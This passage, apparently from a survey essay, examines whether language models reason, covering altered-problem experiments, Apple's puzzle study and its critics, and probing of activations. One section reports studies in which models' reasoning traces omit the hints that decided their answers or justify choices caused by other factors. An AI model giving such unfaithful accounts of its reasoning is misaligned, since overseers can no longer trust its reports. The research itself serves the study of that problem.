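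Model size alone does not seem to explain the observed correlations between tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the tests have an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, and that factor correlates 0.54 with parameter count, so a typical test should correlate about 0.44 with size. If the tests had only size in common, they would correlate about 0.19 with one another instead of 0.73. This calculation is rough because the relationship with size is curved. The rest of the correlation could come from the amount or quality of training data, from contamination, or from a real general ability.

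Even with a perfect measure of training compute, researchers could not tell from a correlation of 0.81 whether more compute builds one general ability that raises every score or many separate skills, since either could produce it. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise if tests draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes.

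Researchers can do experiments on a model that they could never do on a person. For example, they can further train copies of the same model on different subjects, using the same amount of compute for each, and then test every copy on all the subjects. If training in logic improves a shared ability, scores in law and planning should rise too, without any new material on those subjects. Fodor cites a study in which training models on some benchmarks lowered their scores on others. This is evidence against easy transfer, but it does not rule out a shared ability, because the extra training may have overwritten other skills.

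Kearns suggests intervening inside the network, which could also reveal whether a shared mechanism underlies the threshold that Du and colleagues found. Researchers could disable the parts that matter most for logic problems and measure the effect on law, planning and science. They would also need to disable equally large parts chosen at random, since damage anywhere might lower every score. If the parts used for logic support a general ability, disabling them should lower scores across these subjects much more than random damage does, while leaving performance on simple tasks such as spelling intact. If the model has separate skills, the loss should be largely confined to logic.

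## Experiments that alter familiar problems

Outsiders rarely have the access needed to disable parts of a network, but anyone can alter a problem and check whether a model that solved the original can also solve the altered version. If the model relied on memory, a well-chosen change should lower its score.

### What a fall in the score rules out

Some alterations, such as new names, new numbers or an extra, irrelevant sentence, leave the correct method unchanged. Others change a rule so that the old answer is wrong, although the problem looks the same and is no harder. A model that recalls the original will then tend to give the old answer, and that error is easier to interpret than a random mistake.

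| Result | What it counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The score holds with new names and numbers | Memory of the exact question | Memory of a template for such questions |
| The score holds with a changed rule | Memory of the usual solution | A method that works only for this kind of problem |
| The score falls | A method that depends only on what matters | The new version is harder, or the model misread it |

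Robustness, meaning stable performance under such changes, is a criterion that people can fix in advance, as Gilestro demands. Models have often lacked robustness. Fodor cites a study in which GPT-4 solved some versions of a puzzle about false beliefs almost every time but never solved two slightly different ones. In another study, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed models' accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

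A fall in a model's score on an altered problem is hard to interpret without a comparison with people. If people also do worse on the altered version, that version may be harder.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched or outscored people on most of the analogy problems they tested. Some problems used strings of letters, such as asking what i j k should change to if a b c changes to a b d. The usual answer is i j l, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

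Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded with versions that used an invented alphabet, printed in the prompt. If the alphabet begins x, l, k, w, b, then x l k changes to x l w, and l k w should change to l k b. The rule is the same, but having seen "i j k l" many times no longer helps. People still did well, while the GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet, so misunderstanding the set-up was unlikely to be the reason.

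Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems too, which is good evidence that it could find the rule. But people had applied the rule in a scrambled alphabet without a computer, and GPT-4 often could not do so without code. That failure counts against its ability to draw analogies only if keeping track of positions is part of that ability rather than a separate skill.

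### Arithmetic with a useless detail

In 2024 researchers at Apple altered GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems, to make *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed. The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In a question about how many kiwis someone had picked, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

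Scores may have fallen with new numbers because the original questions were in the training data or because the new sums were harder. Subtracting the small kiwis is more revealing, because nothing in the question calls for it. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model could learn to use every number instead of working out what the problem requires. Some pupils probably have the same habit. The Apple researchers did not give the altered questions to people, so the study cannot show how unusual the models' mistake was.

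### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, did include people. It took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

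Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | −34.2 points |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | +30.0 points |

People found the altered riddles much easier, so greater difficulty cannot readily explain why the models did worse on them. In about 91 per cent of their mistakes on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. A reader who saw only the first column might conclude that the models were better than people at flexible thinking.

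Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly whether models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This pattern would result from recalling the old answer, not from a general weakness at riddles.

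The comparison with people is still not quite fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Sunday cannot be misled by remembering it. People do make this kind of mistake with familiar material. For example, many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. A fairer test would give the altered riddles to people who know the originals well.

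The researchers also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so their results describe quick answers. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91 per cent of the time across both kinds of riddle, and its accuracy fell much less than that of the other models. A weakness that varies this much between models of the same period is unlikely to be common to all language models.

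### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and changed their size. The researchers wanted an alternative to mathematics benchmarks, partly because of results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. People had done better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, while models had done worse, perhaps because the older questions were in their training data.

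- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
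- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. They also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that did not write out long reasoning. Those versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones.

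The reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, it mostly collapsed at three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of their allowance left.

When the researchers put a solution procedure in the prompt, performance hardly changed, and the collapse came at about the same puzzle size. They had expected the procedure to help a great deal, since following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure rather than discovering it. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker than it looks, because the supplied procedure was to try each possible move and go back after a dead end. A model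 that followed it faithfully still had a long search to do.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus also considered the results damaging. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi less than 80 per cent of the time, whereas a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn to do it. But neither Marcus nor Shojaee and colleagues reported testing children or adults on writing out hundreds of moves with no mistakes allowed.

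### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The first widely read reply to Apple's paper was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. RCR Wireless' *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'* (2025) reported that the reply had apparently begun as a joke. Two of the reply's objections were still serious enough for Apple to revise its paper.

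River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so models had been marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Apple withdrew those cases. The main result still holds because the models were already failing with three pairs, and that puzzle is solvable.

The other objection was that long solutions do not fit in a model's output. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for 12 disks needs some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 needs 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Apple dropped the sizes above 12. The limit cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But according to Apple's program, the first wrong move at eight disks typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. Stopping early would better explain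 an unfinished list than an illegal move partway through.

### Small errors over many moves

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, pointed out that Apple had not compared its results with those expected from accumulated errors. Independent errors compound over moves as they do over the tokens of an answer, so a model that gets each move right with probability p gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ.

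| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will solve the Tower of Hanoi 73 per cent of the time with five disks but 8 per cent of the time with eight. A sharp drop in the score therefore need not mean that the model has stopped following the method.

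This explanation works less well for River Crossing. If a model makes a mistake by the fourth move half the time, its accuracy per move is about 84 per cent, too low for its mistakes to be occasional slips. Apple suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have been trained on few of them. The puzzle also requires more choices at each step, and the experiment could not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

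*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested the idea of accumulated error much more thoroughly, with eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. Its version of the Tower of Hanoi had ten disks with scrambled labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. The prompt gave the model a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: at move n, write n in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

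They found that pᵐ did not fit the results well, because a model's errors are not independent. In their account, small inaccuracies in how the network weighs earlier tokens build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable quantities, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

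a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 steps, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. The curve looks like a collapse although r and q never change.

The formula fitted most of the tasks well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli infer that the model had been switching methods for numbers of different lengths. The good fit shows that the collapse alone is poor evidence that reasoning breaks down at some level of complexity, but it does not prove their mechanism is right, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. By Lawrence and Maasch's strict standard, such a model would still not be reasoning by the rule it was given.

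### What tools change

Apple's researchers did not let the models run programs. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they nearly always wrote a correct one, but he ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data already, and that a teacher who sets an integration problem learns nothing from a student who uses software. They are right about the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard programming exercise.

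Khan and colleagues provide a better example. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python but carried out a faulty plan without noticing the error. The comparison covers only two models on one difficult case, so it is weak evidence of how often either would succeed.

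*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses randomly generated puzzles to avoid familiar solutions. Each puzzle hides a long formula that turns a row of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The model receives the first part of the formula and 32 examples, and must find the next term among 220 possibilities. This requires canceling the effect of every term it already knows, so the work grows with the length of the known part.

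| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the bottom row were server errors. Without code, both models were close to guessing on the longest formulas. With code, they solved nearly all of them, so they must have been able to work out a suitable procedure for a puzzle they had almost certainly never seen. In a further test on two smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in the prompt but did not let the models run any code. Accuracy fell to about chance, even with several attempts at revision, because the small models could not reliably carry out the steps themselves.

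Whether a test should allow tools depends on the claim. Tools defeat the purpose of testing whether a network can execute a long procedure by itself. But when the claim is that a system can solve unfamiliar problems, banning tools makes as little sense as denying an engineer paper. The people it is compared with should then have the same tools, and the problems should be new enough that a model cannot just recall a finished program.

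### The same puzzles on newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the experiment. His claim is plausible and easy to test, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, so for now the only support for it is his statement.

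The closest published results come from slightly older models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at Blocks World, and that their reasoning gets longer in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The models Apple tested wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them, so that decline is not common to all reasoning models.

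Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with newer models, including GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting. They supplied the solution strategy and in some tests asked for only one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent at any step. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. In these cases, the models had usually chosen a legal move but miscopied the board. In a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

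Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts did not help much on the hard steps, because a model kept making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and combined the predictions. With 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini went from never finishing to finishing 76 per cent of the time. The hard steps also differed from model to model, whereas a barrier inherent in the puzzle, or in language models generally, should have stopped them in more similar places.

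These results are a good reason not to treat a failure in one generation of models as a limit of all language models. To establish such a limit, researchers would need either an argument based on the design that all language models share, or evidence that the same failure persists across generations despite efforts to remove it. The failure to carry out very long computations unaided comes closest to meeting this standard, since Koplow and colleagues found it in models much newer than those Apple tested, but the length at which performance collapses has varied between models.

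Defenders should not rely on future models either, because the claim that the next version will fix a failure cannot be tested until that version arrives, and its success would not show that the earlier models had been reasoning. A rerun would also need new puzzles alongside the old ones, since Apple's have been public since 2025 and developers could have trained models on them. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that newer models have mostly become able to imitate longer procedures, probably without learning the underlying algorithm. Longer puzzles alone cannot test this, because a model that knows the algorithm but makes occasional slips would also fail eventually. Researchers would have to keep the length fixed and change a rule, then see whether the error rate per move rises more for models than for people who know the original puzzle equally well.

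### Right answers from the wrong rule

In all these experiments, researchers infer a model's method from its mistakes. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute also asked models to state their method. They used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, each built around a simple idea such as "inside" or "on top of". Models and people had to produce the missing grid and describe the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each described rule was the intended one, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

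Suppose a puzzle's intended rule is to keep the top shape, but the top shape is also the largest in every example. Someone who keeps the largest shape will get the right grid without finding the intended rule. When the researchers presented the grids as text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did. But the models' stated rules relied on such shortcuts more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often, so accuracy alone overstated how similar the models were to people.

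With pictures, the models produced far fewer correct grids, but they often described the intended rule and then failed to apply it. In this case, a score based only on the grids underestimated how often the models found the rule. Similarly, in Apple's puzzles, having a correct procedure was not enough for models to produce a correct list of moves.

A shortcut that fits every example is less a mistake than a preference for different rules from the ones most people find natural. That preference matters when the rules give different answers, as "keep the top shape" and "keep the largest shape" do on a grid with a small shape on top. Adding such grids would also test the rules a model states. If its stated rule is to keep the top shape but its answers still keep the largest, the stated rule does not describe what it does.

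## Written reasoning steps as evidence of reasoning

A model's stated rule may not be the one it follows. Similarly, the reasoning trace, the much longer text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, may not show how the model reached its answer. Critics complain that we have to guess this from the answers alone, and a trace appears to supply the missing steps.

But the trace is also output, which the network produces one token at a time, just as it produces the answer. Lawrence and Maasch warn against treating it as a substitute for the internal process. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a trace can affect the answer, because the model takes in everything it has written so far before it produces the next token, but only experiments can show whether the trace does affect it.

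The usual training gives little reason to expect a faithful trace, meaning one that correctly reports what produced the answer. Developers mainly reward correct answers, so a muddled trace that ends in the right answer can receive as much reward as a sound one. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training encourages faithfulness. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from open models and small experimental ones.

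People who cite a model's written steps as evidence of reasoning often treat three questions as one: whether writing the steps improves answers, whether the steps cause the answer, and whether they describe what caused it. These questions can have different answers. A pupil might do better with pen and paper only because writing takes time, or might copy a neighbour's answer and then add plausible working.

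### Whether writing steps improves answers

Language models usually answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles about the order of five or seven objects. It solved 58 per cent when it answered at once and 85 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first.

The improvement need not come from what the steps mean. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a network of 34 million parameters to say whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 127, 385 and 608 qualify, because their columns add up to 10, 10 and 20. With 12 numbers in the list, the network was right 66 per cent of the time when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100 per cent of the time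 when a row of dots preceded the answer.

The dots help because the network carries out a round of calculations at every position in the text, so each dot adds another round. Twelve numbers form 66 pairs. The network can add different pairs at different dots and then check whether a third number completes any of them.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which dots did not help. The difference is that Pfau and colleagues trained their networks on a mixture of dots and written-out sums of pairs. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks without them. Networks trained on steps that depended on earlier steps also failed to use the dots in nearly every run. The experiment therefore shows that meaningless text can help a network, but not that ordinary models use their traces this way.

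*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on obscure factual questions, most of which required no chain of steps. The model's accuracy was 20.6 per cent with reasoning switched off, and 26.2 per cent when its reasoning trace was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A single "Let me think." helped less, so some of the benefit came from length alone.

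However, filler never did as well as the real traces. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled in its traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. Traces containing false facts also led to wrong answers more often. The content mattered here, but mainly because recalling related facts helped the model recall the answer.

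### Whether the steps cause the answer

In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained one network on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a path to the goal. For a second network, they swapped the records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze, and the steps had nothing to do with the problem. They trained a third network on only mazes and paths.

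| Training data | Correct paths, familiar kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like maze | Valid traces among correct answers, familiar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% | no traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The network trained on irrelevant traces did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces, so meaningful steps are not necessary for the improvement, at least in small networks that learn only mazes. The network trained on correct traces may still have used its steps, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways.

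Other results suggest that the network's steps and answers were only loosely connected. On mazes harder than any in training, it found few correct paths, and only 52 per cent of those came with a valid trace, compared with 88 per cent on mazes of familiar difficulty. Longer traces leave more room for error, but at the same error rate per token, about 78 per cent of the traces would still have been valid. Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces. In a network trained on another type of maze, it raised accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent while the share of valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

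A more direct test is to alter a trained model's trace and see whether its answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. It reports that inserting a hint into R1's trace made a particular item less likely to appear in its list of answers, by a median of 88 percentage points for extreme hints and 60 for plausible ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared real traces with shuffled ones and found a gap of 7 to 19 percentage points for R1. These results show that traces sometimes affect answers.

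Many individual steps do seem to make little difference. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in one step at a time, cut the trace off there and asked for the result. They measured how much the alteration changed the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

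score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The model's confidence barely depends on this step when the earlier steps are intact, but the step can still lead the model to the answer when they are not.

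On a benchmark of competition mathematics, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps largely preserved its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Some of the low-scoring steps were checks of earlier work. When the researchers introduced errors before a check, a model sometimes wrote out the check correctly and still gave the wrong answer.

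By this measure, a large part of a trace can be padding, but 40 to 70 per cent of the steps in these models affected the answer. The researchers describe the score as approximate and focus on mathematics. A low score also does not prove that a step is fake, since a person who adds up a bill a second time does a real calculation even if the total stays the same.

### Easy questions and hard ones

How much a model depends on its trace varies with the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose questions often take several steps. They interrupted the traces at many points and made the models answer immediately. They also trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal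 activity, and asked another model to judge from the text alone whether the trace had reached an answer.

On MMLU, the forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed a conclusion. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the answer had been over 90 per cent from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text-reading model improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

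Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Smaller versions of R1 needed more of their traces to settle on answers to MMLU questions. An experiment on easy questions may therefore find that a strong model's trace contributes little to its answers, even though the same model relies on its trace for harder questions.

Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0 per cent of R1's steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent otherwise. This suggests that such steps partly reflect uncertainty. But they still appeared when the probe was confident throughout, and the researchers found no consistent link between their timing and shifts in the probe's prediction.

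A probe may detect what a model is about to write instead of what it has decided. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate answer, Han and colleagues' probe identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time but the eventual answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. The final answer was easier to detect in a different set-up, with MMLU questions and another model. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* avoid this problem and show the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

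### Whether the steps describe what caused the answer

A written reasoning step can affect a model's answer without accurately explaining how the model reached it. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning includes it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an influential 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which such hints changed models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

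A later study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced. About 88 per cent of the traces referred to the hint, but only 33 per cent of the final answers did, so the traces were a much better record than the explanations given with the answers. The 88 per cent figure probably overstates how often the traces acknowledged the hint's influence, because the study searched for keywords, and a trace can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer.

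*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because no short text can report everything that happens in a large network. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every omission as deceptive. It is less convincing when the hint decided the answer and the trace gives a different reason, because the trace then misleads readers about the cause.

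Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found more direct evidence of rationalisation. They could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use an external tool, sometimes before it had written any of its trace. When they changed that activity to favour the opposite choice, the model's behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace then often justified the new choice with reasons other than the intervention that had caused it.

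Even correct written steps may explain less than they seem to. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model that works out the perimeter of a right triangle by adding sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. The steps show why 30 is the right answer, but not why the model chose this method or how the network carried it out.

### The case for taking traces seriously

The best argument for treating written steps as evidence of reasoning comes from tasks that a model cannot do without them. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token. Filler tokens such as dots allow more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model without written steps therefore cannot solve some problems when they are long enough. One example is tracking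 five cups through a series of swaps, because each swap acts on the result of the previous one.

Writing removes this limit. The model can write down where the cups are, read that text as new input and work out the next swap. If it reliably solves long problems of this kind, the trace must carry information that the answer depends on. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports this. In that study, when a clue was too complex to use without written steps, only 3 of 21,272 traces plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

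This helps Bubeck's case that OpenAI's model reasoned as a person would when it found the unit distance proof. The proof was long, difficult and new, so the model very probably needed its trace to find it. But a trace can carry necessary information in a form that misleads readers, so needing the trace does not prove that the model reasoned as a person would.

### Approximate retrieval

Another possible explanation of why traces help is Kambhampati's hypothesis of "approximate retrieval", in which the trace adds text to the model's input that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may help but need not form an argument.

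Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, express part of this idea as an inequality. For a task T, some additional text A makes success more likely:

P(success given T and A) > P(success given T alone)

Training teaches a model to write reasoning traces that help it reach correct answers, but doesn't require those traces to make sense to a reader. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when the company trained it to write more readable ones. Some researchers cite this as a reason not to assume that traces are meaningful, though they don't deny that traces can be.

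The inequality cannot distinguish retrieval from reasoning, because a sound derivation also makes success more likely. The two accounts predict different results only if the retrieval account includes the claim that steps help because they resemble training text, not because each follows from the last. One can then compare the two accounts in three ways.

If a model reasons from a step, changing a number in that step should change what follows. If the step only prompts retrieval, a small change that leaves the text looking much the same should have little effect. In tests with altered steps, many changes had almost no effect, while a few had a large one.

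The two accounts also make different predictions about the length of a trace. A model that works through a problem should usually write more when the problem requires more steps, even if the problem is unfamiliar. That relationship could break down away from the training data if the model is retrieving instead, and it did in the maze experiments. The rank correlation between the length of the network's trace and that of the search algorithm was 0.98 on the familiar kind of maze and 0.02 on another kind. A network trained on complex mazes also often wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls. This is good evidence for retrieval in those small networks. Recent Gemini models do write more for longer plans in Blocks World, but both accounts predict this because the puzzle is familiar.

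The accounts differ most on new problems. A model that retrieves should do much worse as problems become less like its training data, even if the number and difficulty of the steps stay the same. The unit distance proof counts against any simple version of the retrieval hypothesis, since there was no solution to retrieve. Kambhampati can reply that the model combined familiar pieces. But people also build proofs that way, so he would have to say how new a combination must be before it counts as reasoning. Without such a limit, "approximate retrieval" could describe any success.

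In a study by Kambhampati's group, people who could not check a model's answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when they also saw the reasoning trace or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the solution itself, and this advice does not depend on the hypothesis.

### People also misreport their reasons

People often explain their own choices wrongly. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered.

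An unfaithful trace does not prove that a model cannot reason. People in the stockings study also misreported the reasons for their choices, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. A mathematician may misremember how they arrived at an idea and still have reached it by reasoning.

If people's sincere accounts of their own thinking are unreliable, that is a reason to distrust a model's written reasoning steps as well. We have other evidence that people reason, such as how they handle unfamiliar problems, and we need evidence of that kind for a model too.

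The comparison is also inexact because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers. A closer human parallel is someone writing out long division, who would get a different result after changing a digit halfway through. Altering a model's trace in this way sometimes changes its answer, but not always, and the shoppers' mistake does not excuse the failures.

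## What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can examine the calculations that produce a model's trace and answer, as well as the text itself. They can use this to test whether text that reads like reasoning came from reasoning, instead of assuming it did. Two networks might write identical text, one by applying a rule and the other by recalling similar examples, but their calculations would differ. Definitions like Lawrence and Maasch's, which concern how a system reaches its answers, call for this kind of evidence.

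### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers will stand for.

Researchers read information out of a model's activations by training a probe to predict some fact from them. Suppose they record a model's activations for the names of 10,000 towns and train a probe on the longitudes of 8,000. If the probe can then predict the other 2,000 longitudes, the activations contain information about location. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little calculation of its own, but a nonlinear probe is a small neural network and may calculate the fact from other information in the activations.

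A linear probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. If they replace the activations for "Paris" with those for "Rome", a model asked to name the city's country should answer "Italy". The prediction has to be specific, because damage to almost any part of a network will change its output somehow.

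### A map from an untrained network

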